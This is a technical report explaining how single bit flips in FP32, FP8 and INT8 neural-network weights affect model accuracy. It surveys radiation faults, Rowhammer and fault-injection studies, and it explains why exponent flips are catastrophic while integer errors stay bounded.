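# Bit-flip faults in FP8, INT8 and FP32 neural network weights

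## How weights are stored and how their bits get flipped

A neural network computes its output, such as the label "cat" for a photograph, through long chains of multiplication and addition. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights, and the network normally uses the same ones for every input until someone retrains or replaces the model. A small image classifier may have half a million weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions.

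Computers store each weight in memory as a short row of bits. A bit flip is an unintended change of one bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The damage depends on which bit flips and on the number format, which defines how the bits represent a number. In FP32, the standard 32-bit floating-point format, a single flip can turn a weight of 0.02 into a number 37 digits long. Many deployed models instead use 8-bit formats, in which a flip cannot produce such an extreme change, though these formats have failure modes of their own.

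### FP32, FP8 and INT8

Floating point is scientific notation in base two. Each number has a sign bit s, an exponent field e and a mantissa field m, and its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − B) × (1 + m/2^M)

M is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias B is a constant subtracted from the exponent field e so that the format can represent negative powers of 2. When e is 0, the leading 1 is dropped and the value is (−1)^s × 2^(1 − B) × m/2^M, which covers zero and very small numbers. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022) defined the two 8-bit floating-point layouts now in common use, E4M3 (4 exponent bits, 3 mantissa bits) and E5M2 (5 and 2). With bits numbered from 0 at the least significant end, the fields are as follows:

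| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Bias | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | bit 31 | bits 23–30 | bits 0–22 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 E4M3 | bit 7 | bits 3–6 | bits 0–2 | 7 | 448 |
| FP8 E5M2 | bit 7 | bits 2–6 | bits 0–1 | 15 | 57,344 |

All three formats also reserve some codes for special values such as NaN ("not a number"). Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and E5M2 for gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, so an FP8 weight is usually in E4M3 format.

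INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127 in two's complement, where the top bit, bit 7, is worth −128 and bits 6 down to 0 are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The code 00000101 is therefore 5, and 11111011 is −128 + 123 = −5. Neighbouring INT8 values are always one apart, whereas the gaps between floating-point values widen as the numbers grow, reaching 32 near the top of E4M3.

Weights are mostly small fractions, which INT8 cannot represent directly and FP8 represents poorly. The software therefore stores a scale factor S for each group of weights and recovers a weight by multiplying its code by S. A group may be a layer's whole weight array or one channel, the slice of the array that feeds a single output. Under absmax scaling, S is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by the largest code, which is 127 for INT8 and 448 for E4M3. (FP8 papers often give the reciprocal of S,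 which multiplies the weights before conversion.) INT8 schemes can add an offset, called the zero-point, but absmax scaling leaves it at zero. Absmax scaling also means that an intact INT8 weight never has the code −128.

Take a weight of 0.02 in a group whose largest weight is 0.5.

- FP32 needs no scale factor. 0.02 is 1.28 × 2^−6, so the exponent field holds −6 + 127 = 121 and the mantissa field holds 0.28 × 2^23, rounded to 2,348,810. The bits are 0 01111001 01000111101011100001010, and the rounding error is far below one part in a million.
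- In INT8, S is 0.5/127, about 0.00394. Dividing gives 5.08, which rounds to 5. The bits are 00000101 and the recovered weight is 0.0197.
- In E4M3, S is 0.5/448, about 0.00112, and dividing gives 17.92. Between 16 and 32 the format has only every second whole number, so the nearest value is 18, or 1.125 × 2^4. The exponent field holds 4 + 7 = 11 and the mantissa field 1. The bits are 0 1011 001 and the recovered weight is 0.0201.
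- In E5M2 the scaled value is about 2,294 and the nearest available number is 2,048. The bits are 0 11010 00 and the recovered weight is 0.0179, more than 10% off, which makes it easy to see why E5M2 is a poor choice for weights.

Some software converts to E4M3 without a scale factor. The same weight is then stored as 0 0001 010, which represents 0.0195. Its value barely changes, but its exponent bits are quite different from those it gets with a scale factor, and flipping any one of them has a quite different effect.

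People accept the rounding because 8-bit weights take a quarter of the memory of FP32 weights. A billion of them fit in one gigabyte instead of four, and the chip moves a quarter as much data for each pass over the model. Arithmetic on short numbers also needs less circuitry, and INT8 needs less than FP8. In *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference*, van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) estimated that an E4M3 multiply-and-add unit needs 53% more logic gates than an INT8 one, and 183% more if it adds up its results in FP32. But FP8 has finer steps near zero for the same range, which helps when a few weights or activations (the values passed between layers) are much larger than the rest. Micikevicius and colleagues found that converting the language model BERT Base to INT8 cut its score on a question-answering test from 88.2 to 76.9, while converting it to E4M3 left the score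 at 88.1.

### Where flips come from

Radiation is the classic cause of bit flips. A neutron from a cosmic-ray shower, or an alpha particle from the chip's own packaging, can leave enough charge in a memory cell to change its contents. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of accelerators for small devices, lists voltage noise and timing violations alongside radiation, and notes that lowering the supply voltage to save power makes such errors more likely. Ageing acts more slowly, as cells and transistors degrade with use until some cells no longer hold their charge long enough or stick at one value. A stuck cell causes an error only when the correct bit differs from the stuck value, but reloading the model does not fix it.

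Most servers protect against all this with error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits beside the data. The usual scheme repairs any single flipped bit in a block and detects two but cannot repair them. Most flips are therefore corrected before anyone can count them. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 data-centre GPUs for 855 days and found double-bit errors rare, but single-bit errors never reached their logs because the hardware had already fixed them. Figures from less protected memory are higher. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a Huawei study of 15,000 AI accelerators with a mean of 35 memory errors per device per month, on a generation of stacked memory that had no correction inside the memory chip. It also cites Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted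 the work 72 times on 16,384 GPUs, or once every 18 hours for the cluster and roughly once every 34 years per GPU.

Attackers can cause flips deliberately. In electromagnetic fault injection, a generator sends a sharp pulse into a nearby chip, which can flip bits in its memory or make the processor skip an instruction. The equipment is fairly cheap and leaves the chip intact, but the attacker has to be close to the device. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) used such pulses on a memory chip holding the weights of four image classifiers.

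Rowhammer flips bits in memory without physical access to the machine. Ordinary memory (DRAM) stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and a program that accesses some rows often enough can make cells in neighbouring rows leak charge until their bits flip. Researchers have known about this on CPUs for over a decade, but *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration on GPUs, where most large models run. It used the flips to damage a model's weights.

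Until this year, GPU Rowhammer produced few flips. Four earlier attacks on the NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card reached 16, 18, 45 and 758 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached 114,488 on the same card, 377,552 on the RTX A5000, about 75,000 on the A4500 and about 73,000 on the A4000. *GPUThor*'s figures are extrapolated from tests of four memory banks on each card. Even the highest is only about 4 or 5 flipped bits in every 100,000.

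ECC had stopped all the earlier attacks, so NVIDIA recommended it. Against GPUThor it stops most flips but not all of them. In the banks tested with ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places where two bits flipped within one 16-byte block, which ECC would detect but not repair, and 2 places where three did, which it would miss. Their averages per bank imply roughly 190,000 flips, so ECC would have repaired more than 99% of them. With ECC on, the A6000 still had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until it was reset. The researchers also gained full control of a machine whose GPU had ECC enabled. Neither result is an attack on weights, although someone with full control of a machine can rewrite the weights directly. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), an advisory for research computing sites, relays NVIDIA's current advice to keep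 ECC on, combine it with isolation of the host's memory, and not treat it as a complete mitigation by itself.

All four cards use GDDR6 memory. Many data-centre GPUs use HBM instead, and Lin and colleagues leave exploits on its newer versions to future work.

### Random or chosen, lasting or passing

A bit flip's effect on a model's accuracy depends less on what caused the flip than on whether its position was random or chosen. A random flip hits a position drawn uniformly from all the stored bits. A chosen flip hits a position that someone selected to damage the model, usually after searching the weights for the few bits that matter most. A number of flips that is harmless at random positions can ruin the model at chosen ones, so results for one kind of flip are a poor guide to the other.

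Real faults fit these two definitions imperfectly. Faults caused by radiation are close to random. An attacker triggers an electromagnetic pulse deliberately but has little control over which bits change. Those changes may not be uniform either. Breier and colleagues tracked how often corrupted bytes ended up as all ones or nearly all ones, which uniform flips would seldom produce. Rowhammer can flip only susceptible cells, so an attacker may not be able to flip a particular bit.

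Flips also differ in how long they last. A corrupted weight affects every later inference (a single run of the model on one input) until something restores the weight or reloads the model. An error in the computation itself, such as in one activation, affects only one inference. *TreeFI* (2026) points out that a faulty weight has the same value whatever the input, so researchers can corrupt it once and run the whole test set. The effect of an activation fault depends on the input, so they have to sample faults and inputs together. Engineers call a particle strike a transient fault because it is over in an instant, but the weight it hits remains wrong. From here on, this report covers lasting corruption of weights.

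### How researchers inject faults in software

Hardware experiments are slow and hard to repeat, so most of the evidence comes from software that flips the bits. The bit error rate (BER), the share of stored bits that are flipped, measures how much corruption the software introduces. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) treats the BER as the probability that each bit flips, independently of the others. The program generates a random mask with a 1 at every position to be flipped. It then combines the mask with the weight's bits by exclusive-or, which inverts only the marked bits, and reads the result back as a number.

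In a typical experiment, researchers measure the intact model's accuracy on a fixed set of test inputs, draw a set of bit positions, flip those bits, and measure accuracy again on the same inputs. They then restore the weights and repeat with new positions. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) used a small image classifier with about 600,000 weights and 8,000 test inputs. They drew three random sequences of flips for each format and tested the model after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips of each sequence. This gives 18 corrupted models per format but, as they acknowledge, only three independent samples, because the first 10 flips in a sequence are also among its first 50. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) also builds larger sets of errors by adding to smaller ones, but uses 50 simulated chips instead of three sequences.

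Testing every bit is rarely practical. Even that small classifier has 19.2 million bits in FP32, and each one needs its own run over the test set. *TreeFI* reduces the work by sorting weights into intervals where a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It then decides how many faults to inject in each interval and combines the results into one failure rate.

The same number of flips gives a higher BER in a model with fewer bits. In the *TERMon* classifier, 500 flips are a BER of 2.6 × 10^−5 in FP32 but 1.0 × 10^−4 in FP8, which uses a quarter as many bits. Comparing formats at equal flip counts is therefore a harsher test of the 8-bit model than comparing them at equal BER. Some studies also inject faults differently. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) sets the probability that a weight is hit and flips exactly one bit in each hit weight, so dividing its rate by the number of bits per weight gives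 the BER. *AFarePart* flips only the least significant bits of 8-bit weights, on the grounds that such faults are more frequent in low-power systems. This is a much milder test than flipping bits uniformly, so its results do not apply to uniform flips.

How trials are scored matters as much as the dose of bit flips. *RAPID-DNN* averages the accuracy loss over all trials, which is reasonable if the trials have similar results, but with bit flips they often don't. An average loss of 10 points can mean that every trial lost 10, or that one trial in seven lost 70 and the others lost nothing, and an engineer would respond very differently to each. The alternative is to sort the trials into harmful corruptions, which clearly lower accuracy, and benign ones, which leave it practically unchanged, and to report how many fall on each side of a stated threshold. This requires many trials when harmful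 corruptions are rare. If one corruption in twenty is harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful corruption is about 86% in three independent trials and about 8% in fifty.

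## FP32 weights and the exponent bit that does most of the damage

FP32 stores the example weight 0.02 as 1.28 × 2^−6. A random flip can hit any of the 32 bits, and the effect ranges from a change in the ninth decimal place to a weight larger than any number the network normally computes.

A mantissa flip adds a binary fraction to the 1.28 or subtracts one from it. The top mantissa bit, bit 22, represents 1/2, bit 21 represents 1/4, and so on down to bit 0, which represents 2^−23. The number in front of the power of two is always at least 1, so a mantissa flip changes a weight by at most half its size, and usually by far less. A sign flip turns 0.02 into −0.02, a change of twice the weight's size.

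Exponent flips multiply or divide. Bit 23 is worth 1 in the exponent field, bit 24 is worth 2, and the values keep doubling up to bit 30, which is worth 128. Turning a bit worth k from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^k, and turning it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by 2^k. For 0.02 the results are:

| Flipped bit | Effect | 0.02 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | negates | −0.02 |
| 30 | × 2^128 | 6.8 × 10^36 |
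| 29 | ÷ 2^64 | 1.1 × 10^−21 |
| 28 | ÷ 2^32 | 4.7 × 10^−12 |
| 27 | ÷ 2^16 | 0.0000003 |
| 26 | ÷ 2^8 | 0.00008 |
| 25 | × 2^4 | 0.32 |
| 24 | × 2^2 | 0.08 |
| 23 | ÷ 2 | 0.01 |
| 22 (top mantissa bit) | adds 0.0078 | 0.028 |
| 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | adds 0.000000002 | 0.020000002 |

### Why bit 30 multiplies by 2^128

FP32 has an exponent bias of 127, so a weight with magnitude below 2 has an exponent field of at most 127 (01111111 in binary), and the top exponent bit is 0. Nearly all trained weights are in this range. *UniCASE* (2026), a study of error correction for 16-bit weights, found that the weights of the networks it examined cluster around zero in a roughly bell-shaped distribution and use only a small part of the floating-point range.

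Flipping bit 30 of such a weight therefore adds 128 to the exponent field. For 0.02, the field goes from 121 to 249 and the power of two from −6 to 122, so the weight becomes 1.28 × 2^122, or about 6.8 × 10^36. The same calculation works for any normal weight with magnitude below 1, because its exponent field is at most 126. The flip raises the field to at most 254, the highest value FP32 uses for finite numbers.

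Weights from 1 up to but not including 2 have an exponent field of 127. Flipping bit 30 changes the field to 255, which FP32 reserves for infinity and NaN, so a weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity and any other weight in that range becomes NaN. A weight of 0 has only zero bits, so the flip turns it into 2. This error is milder, but it could matter in a pruned network, where developers have set many weights to zero. A weight of 2 or more already has a 1 in bit 30, so the flip shrinks it to nearly zero.

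Flipping any bit other than bit 30 leaves an ordinary weight below 2 in magnitude, because bit 30 stays 0. Flipping one of the lowest exponent bits can enlarge a weight, but only within that limit. Bits 27, 28 and 29 are all 1 in any weight between about 0.00003 and 2, and flipping one of them shrinks the weight to almost zero. Networks usually cope well with that. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) could remove the least important 65% of the weights from two small classifiers before accuracy fell.

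A random flip is equally likely to hit any of the 32 bits. A flip in the top exponent bit can be catastrophic, while flips in the 23 mantissa bits have minor effects. Flips in the sign bit or the seven lower exponent bits can do harm, but they seldom change a weight by much because most weights are small.

Models can tolerate far more mantissa errors than a few random flips. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that flipped one bit position at a time in every number of the targeted arrays. In FP32, any one of the lowest 15 mantissa bits could be flipped this way in every model tested without exceeding the quality limit, which for classifiers was a loss of one percentage point. The figure of 15 comes from PixArt-α, an image generator. In 11 of the 15 models with an FP32 result, each of the 23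 mantissa bits could be flipped within the limit. The faults were mostly in intermediate results, not stored weights, so the thresholds don't carry over exactly, but a mantissa flip changes either kind of number by the same proportion.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) show in *From Arithmetic to Logic* that flipping exponent bit j of a floating-point weight, counted from 0 within the exponent field, multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). Bit 30 of an FP32 number is bit 7 of its exponent, so flipping it changes the weight by a factor of 2^128. They also derive the average value of a corrupted weight at a BER of p, leaving out infinity and NaN. For a weight of 0.02, this average is roughly p × 6.8 × 10^36. At a BER of one in a billion, it is 6.8 × 10^27, even though only about one such weight in 31 million has any flipped bit. They rank floating point as the most fragile family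 of formats based on similar averages (strictly, averages of the squared error). The ranking is right about how bad a flip can get, but the average is almost no guide to how often a flip does harm.

### From one weight to a wrong answer

In a small, fully connected classifier, each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in image classifiers is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

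Suppose the corrupted weight of 6.8 × 10^36 multiplies an input of 0.5, and the unit's other products add up to 1.2. FP32 keeps only about seven significant digits, so the sum is rounded to 3.4 × 10^36 and the 1.2 is lost. ReLU then passes the sum on unchanged. Bacellar and colleagues prove more generally that if a unit was already active, ReLU does not reduce a positive error, however large.

Every unit in the next layer now receives 3.4 × 10^36 times one of its own weights. If that weight is 0.03, the unit's sum is about 10^35. If it is −0.05, the sum is hugely negative and ReLU makes it zero. Either way, the unit's other inputs are too small to affect the result, here and in every later layer. The last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. All the scores are multiples of the same enormous number, so their ranking depends on the weights, not on the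 image. The model therefore gives the same label to every image for which the corrupted weight's input is above zero. With ten equally common classes, that label is correct for about one image in ten.

Later layers do little to remove the error. Bacellar and colleagues use a simple model in which each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by a fixed factor. If that factor were a half, it would take about 120 layers to bring 3.4 × 10^36 down to the size of an ordinary activation. If the layers enlarge the error instead, a factor of 100 is enough to exceed FP32's limit and produce infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying it by zero, gives NaN, and soon the network has no usable scores.

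### Half of the bit-30 flips do nothing much

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), the first thorough test, found that flipping bit 30 ruins the model for only about half of its weights. Researchers had generally thought of neural networks as tolerant of damage to their weights, partly because a network can lose many of them with little effect. Hong and colleagues took eight small classifiers of handwritten digits, flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measured accuracy over the whole test set after each flip. They called a weight vulnerable if at least one of its bits, when flipped, lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. A model that started at 95.7% would have to fall below about 86.1%.

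In the study's baseline digit classifier, 10,972 of 21,840 weights (50.2%) were vulnerable. Across all 19 models in the study, the share of vulnerable weights ranged from 40% to 99%, and every model had at least one weight in which a single bit flip eliminated over 90% of the model's accuracy.

Their counts can also be used to check the one-in-32 estimate. The baseline model has 698,880 bits, and 11,019 of the sign and exponent flips were harmful. That is 1.6% of all bits, or one in 63, about half the estimate. The count leaves out mantissa flips, which were mostly harmless. If flips act independently, ten random flips in this model have about a 15% chance of including a harmful one, and a hundred have about an 80% chance. In the five models for which they report direction, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1, as expected, since flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight.

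About half of bit-30 flips do little damage, mainly because about half of all weights are negative. Flipping bit 30 of −0.02, for example, gives −6.8 × 10^36. The inputs to most layers have already been through a ReLU and cannot be negative, so the unit's sum becomes hugely negative and its own ReLU outputs zero. The model loses one unit, which usually has little effect.

Hong and colleagues confirmed this explanation by replacing ReLU with PReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The huge negative numbers then got through, and the vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. Harmful flips rose to 21,711 out of 698,976 bits, or about one in 32, which nearly matches the one top exponent bit in each 32-bit weight.

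The first and last layers are exceptions, where negative weights were vulnerable too. The last layer usually has no ReLU, and a model never predicts a class with a hugely negative score, so a ten-class model loses about a tenth of its accuracy. The first layer's inputs are pixel values, which software often rescales so that many are negative, and a negative weight times a negative pixel value is positive. Hong and colleagues suggest another reason, that damage in the first layer acts much like damage to the image itself.

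A flip can also be harmless when the weight's input is zero. ReLU sets many activations to zero, and zero times 6.8 × 10^36 is still zero. An input may be zero for some images and not others, so if it is above zero for only 3% of images, the flip can spoil at most that 3%. A zero input doesn't protect against flips in weights between 1 and 2, because these weights become NaN, and zero times NaN is NaN.

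Corrupting some stored numbers does little harm. InceptionV3, one of the larger image classifiers in the 2019 study, had an unusually low vulnerable share of 40.8%. That figure includes the weights of extra classifiers used only in training, and without them the share was 46.5%. Hong and colleagues also found little damage from corrupting the running means and variances that batch normalisation uses to rescale activations. A huge variance only silences a channel, because the network divides by the variance's square root.

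Doubling the width of every layer left the vulnerable share at 50.0%, because the corrupted weight is large enough to dominate two hundred other inputs as easily as one hundred. Dropout and batch normalisation, two training techniques that tend to keep weights small, lowered the share by at most 6.3 percentage points. Flipping the exponent bit turns a weight of 0.02 into 6.8 × 10^36 and a weight of 0.002 into 6.8 × 10^35, and the model fails in both cases.

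Capping activations with ReLU6, which works like ReLU but outputs at most 6, cut the vulnerable share of the image classifier AlexNet from 47% to 3%. Range checks on activations rely on the same principle.

### How much of the harm sits in bit 30

Hong and colleagues estimated that a full test of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, would take 942 days. For their five largest models, they therefore flipped only bit 30, in random samples of 20,000 weights, and used a tenth of the validation images. They showed that bit-30 flips are harmful in large models, but they did not test flips of other bits in those models.

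The best figures on bit position come from Pranto and colleagues, who propose a training method that makes a model less sensitive to changes in its weights. They retrained the 2019 baseline classifier and found 48.3% of its weights vulnerable by the same 10% criterion, close to the original result. Of the harmful flips in the sign and exponent bits, about 93% were in the top exponent bit in this model, and 91.4% in LeNet, a digit classifier with about 44,000 weights. Both papers number bits from 1, so their 31st bit is bit 30 here.

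Most of the remaining 7 to 9% were in bits 25 and 26, with a few in bit 27 in LeNet. These flips were probably harmful because they can still raise a weight close to the ceiling of 2. For example, flipping bit 26 multiplies a weight of 0.007 by 256 and gives 1.8, which is far below 10^36 but much larger than the neighbouring weights. In a small network, one such weight can be enough to cause harm. In ResNet18, a larger classifier tested only on its exponent bits, a few harmful flips were in bits 28 and 29. Flips in those bits either shrink an ordinary weight to almost zero or enlarge an extremely small one, and the paper does not report which happened.

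The vulnerable share was similar in DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer, where flipping bit 30 was harmful in 43.7% of the weights. The new training method, which was designed to reduce this vulnerability, lowered the share to 36.8% in DeiT-tiny and from 48.3% to 38.8% in the baseline digit classifier.

### Narrower exponents

If the size of the exponent jump causes the damage, formats with fewer exponent bits should suffer less. In a format with E exponent bits, flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a normal weight by 2^(2^(E−1)). Three 16-bit formats make a convenient comparison because they differ only in how they divide the bits between exponent and mantissa:

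| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Top-bit multiplier | 0.02 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4M11 | 4 | 11 | 256 | 5.1 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,536 | 1,311 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2^128 | 6.8 × 10^36 |

(The last column assumes the usual bias and no scale factor.)

Haripriya and Tudu compared 14 number formats in *Fault Robustness of Custom Floating-Point and Integer Formats* (ICML 2026) by simulating random multi-bit memory faults in three compact image classifiers on three image datasets. The worst-case accuracy loss from exponent faults averaged 6.1% for E4M11, 34.6% for FP16 and 36.2% for BF16. Without faults, E4M11 was only 0.23% less accurate than FP32, despite its narrower exponent.

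The explanation predicts the large gap between E4M11 and FP16. When the other weights are a few hundredths, a corrupted weight of 5.1, as in E4M11, is near the point where the unit's other inputs can still affect its sum. A weight of 1,311, as in FP16, already dominates the sum. Making it larger changes little, so the gap between FP16 and BF16 is tiny even though BF16's multiplier is 2^112 times as large.

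The study's abstract does not give a fault rate, define "worst-case", or make clear whether the losses are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. It also gives no FP32 result under faults. BF16 is a reasonable stand-in because it has the same eight exponent bits, but its top exponent bit is one of 16 bits instead of one of 32, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit it.

An earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt that exponent width is the only thing that matters. In *MPGemmFI*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2023) flipped bits in the partial results of matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA GPU and found BF16 on average 3.97 times as vulnerable as FP16. It was also 3.11 times as vulnerable as TF32, a 19-bit format with 10 mantissa bits. Exponent width cannot explain the difference from TF32, because both formats have 8 exponent bits. Fang and colleagues point to the ratio of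 exponent to mantissa bits, but exponent bits make up 50% of BF16 and 42% of TF32, which seems too small a difference to account for a factor of three. The experiment is weaker evidence about weights than the comparison of E4M11, FP16 and BF16, because its faults hit intermediate results instead of stored weights.

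## INT8 weights and why their errors stay bounded

An INT8 code has no exponent, and each bit has a fixed place value. Flipping bit k therefore moves the code up or down by 2^k and the weight by 2^k × S, where S is the scale factor. The size of the change depends on the bit and on S, but not on the weight's value.

The example weight of 0.02, in a group whose largest weight is 0.5, has the code 5 (00000101) and a scale factor of about 0.00394. One step between neighbouring codes is worth S, and the eight possible flips are:

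| Flipped bit | Change in steps | Code becomes | Weight becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −128 | −123 | −0.484 |
| 6 | +64 | 69 | 0.272 |
| 5 | +32 | 37 | 0.146 |
| 4 | +16 | 21 | 0.083 |
| 3 | +8 | 13 | 0.051 |
| 2 | −4 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 1 | +2 | 7 | 0.028 |
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0.016 |

Flipping bit 7, often called the sign bit, turns 5 into −123 and 127 into −1. A small weight becomes one of the largest in its group in magnitude, and a large one ends up near zero. In FP32, flipping the sign bit only negates the weight.

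Every pattern of eight bits in INT8 represents an integer from −128 to 127, so none represents infinity or NaN. However many bits flip in a weight, its value stays between −128 × S and 127 × S, where S is the scale factor. Under absmax scaling, the intact weight with the largest magnitude has the code 127 or −127, so a corrupted weight can exceed that magnitude by at most one step, or 0.8%.

### The size of a random flip

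A random flip is equally likely to hit any of the eight bits. The root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared change, is the most useful single figure because it also gives the likely size of many independent errors added together:

√((1 + 4 + 16 + … + 16,384) / 8) = √(21,845 / 8) ≈ 52.3 steps

Dividing by 127 gives 0.41 of the largest weight in the group. In the example that is 0.21, or ten times the weight itself.

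Bit 7 accounts for 75% of the average squared change and bit 6 for another 19%. Half of all flips (bits 0 to 3) move the weight by 8 steps or fewer, at most 6% of the largest weight. In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) measured the damage from bit flips in small networks with short fixed-point weights, including one that compresses particle-detector data at CERN. They found that, with few exceptions, a higher bit in a weight was at least as sensitive as a lower one.

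### Why one error gets diluted

An error of ten times the weight sounds serious, but a unit in the network adds up many products, and only one of them is wrong. Suppose a unit has n inputs of similar size and weights of mixed sign. The products partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly with √n. A random flip in one weight then changes the sum by about

0.41 × (largest weight / RMS weight) / √n

as a fraction of its usual size. With 512 inputs, a largest weight of 0.5 and an RMS weight of 0.1, this is 9%. A bit-7 flip, the worst case, changes the sum by 22%. If the next layer's units also have 512 inputs of similar size, the 9% error in one of them shifts each of their sums by about 0.4%. By the last layer the class scores have barely moved, and the label changes only for images where the top two classes were almost tied. The error from the corrupted FP32 weight of 6.8 × 10^36 follows the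 same path, but no realistic number of other inputs could dilute it.

The error from a flipped bit is diluted less in units with few inputs. Some compact image classifiers have layers in which each output is the sum of only nine products. With the same weights, a random flip in such a layer changes the sum by 68%.

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The network lost less than 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They also report that a single flip in quantised weights (weights converted to a short format) caused no observable loss 99% of the time. The standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so at 8 bits each, 100 flips are a bit error rate (BER) of roughly 5 × 10^−5. This test was a baseline for an attack with chosen flips, which did far more damage with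 far fewer bits.

Networks can tolerate much higher rates too. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) studied chips that save power by running their memory at a voltage low enough to cause errors. Accepting a bit error rate (BER) of 1% saves roughly 30% of the memory's energy. Rounding the weights to 8 bits gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.6 decibels, so the rounding errors were about 2% as large as the weights. Flips at a BER of 1% gave −0.65 decibels, so the errors were slightly larger than the weights in RMS terms. A CIFAR-10 classifier with the same quantisation scheme still labelled 68% of images correctly at that BER, down from 96%, because the errors have mixed signs and largely cancel in the sums, while the contributions of the intact weights still add up.

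### Expected error when many bits flip

Bacellar and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general framework in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. They consider one unit, with inputs x_i and weights w_i, whose sum before the activation function is y. Every stored bit flips independently with probability p, the BER. For B-bit integer weights, the expected squared difference between the corrupted sum y′ and the correct one is

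E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σ x_i² + p² × (Σ x_i(1 + 2w_i))²

The first term is the variance, which measures how much the error varies from one set of flips to another. Its middle factor is the sum of the squared place values, 21,845 for INT8, which is eight times the mean square of a single flip. The second term is the squared bias, the part of the error that does not average out. The bias exists because flips on average move a code towards the middle of its range. A scale factor S multiplies both terms by S², as long as S itself is intact. Inputs of zero drop out of both sums, so a layer that follows a ReLU usually has a smaller error.

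The floating-point formula has the same two parts:

E[(y′ − y)²] = Σ x_i²(Ω_i − Γ_i²) + (Σ x_i(Γ_i − w_i))²

Here Γ_i is the average value of the corrupted weight and Ω_i is the average of its square, again leaving out infinity and NaN. Both depend on the weight's own bits. At a low BER and with an input of 1, the example weight of 0.02 contributes a variance of about 0.34 × p in INT8 and 4.6 × 10^73 × p in FP32. Bacellar and colleagues rank scaled integers above floating point but below plain integers, because a flip in a shared scale factor affects the whole layer.

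Their conclusion that lower precision is better in general holds for plain integers but not for weights with absmax scaling. They base it on the factor (4^B − 1)/3, which falls to about a quarter with each bit removed. But absmax scaling makes the steps larger when there are fewer codes, which cancels the benefit. With scaling, the variance per weight (again for an input of 1) is 1.35 × p times the squared largest weight for 8 bits and 1.73 × p times for 4 bits. A 4-bit weight has half as many bits to flip, but each random flip moves it by 0.66 of the largest weight instead of 0.41.

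Measurements disagree on whether integer weights tolerate bit flips better at lower precision. At a BER of 1%, the best comparable pair of classifiers in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, an earlier paper by Stutz and colleagues, had test errors of 7.4% with 8-bit weights and 8.3% with 4-bit weights. The scaled formula predicts a difference in this direction, but the 4-bit network was also slightly worse without flips. Bacellar and colleagues report that resilience rose steadily as precision fell, based on about 100 random trials per point. Their tests used scaled integers, so their formula for plain integers cannot explain the result. Overall, the evidence strongly favors integers over floating point but does not clearly favor 4 bits over 8.

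They also predict that wide layers suffer most, because the squared bias grows with the square of the number of inputs. Their evidence comes from FP32 classifiers of handwritten digits. At a BER of 10^−5, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 units stayed accurate. But at that BER, the squared bias given by the formula is at most about 1% of the variance in a layer with 1,000 inputs. A simpler explanation is that the wide network stores 16 times as many bits. It receives about 260 flips, eight of them in bit 30, while the narrow one receives about 16 and has a roughly even chance of having none in bit 30.

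The framework assumes that bits flip independently, so faults that affect whole rows of memory can do more damage than it predicts. It also estimates only the error in a sum, and a network can tolerate a lot of that error before its accuracy falls.

### How range and scale change the damage

The bound on an INT8 error grows with the group's range. Suppose one weight in the example group is 5 instead of 0.5. Absmax scaling makes S ten times as large, so every flip in the group moves its weight ten times as far. A bit-7 flip now shifts the weight of 0.02 by 5.04. The outlier also makes rounding coarser, but that is a much smaller problem.

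Giving each channel its own scale factor confines the effect of an outlier to that channel. The other channels keep their small quantization steps, so the outlier does not increase the error from a bit flip in them. This requires storing a few more scale factors.

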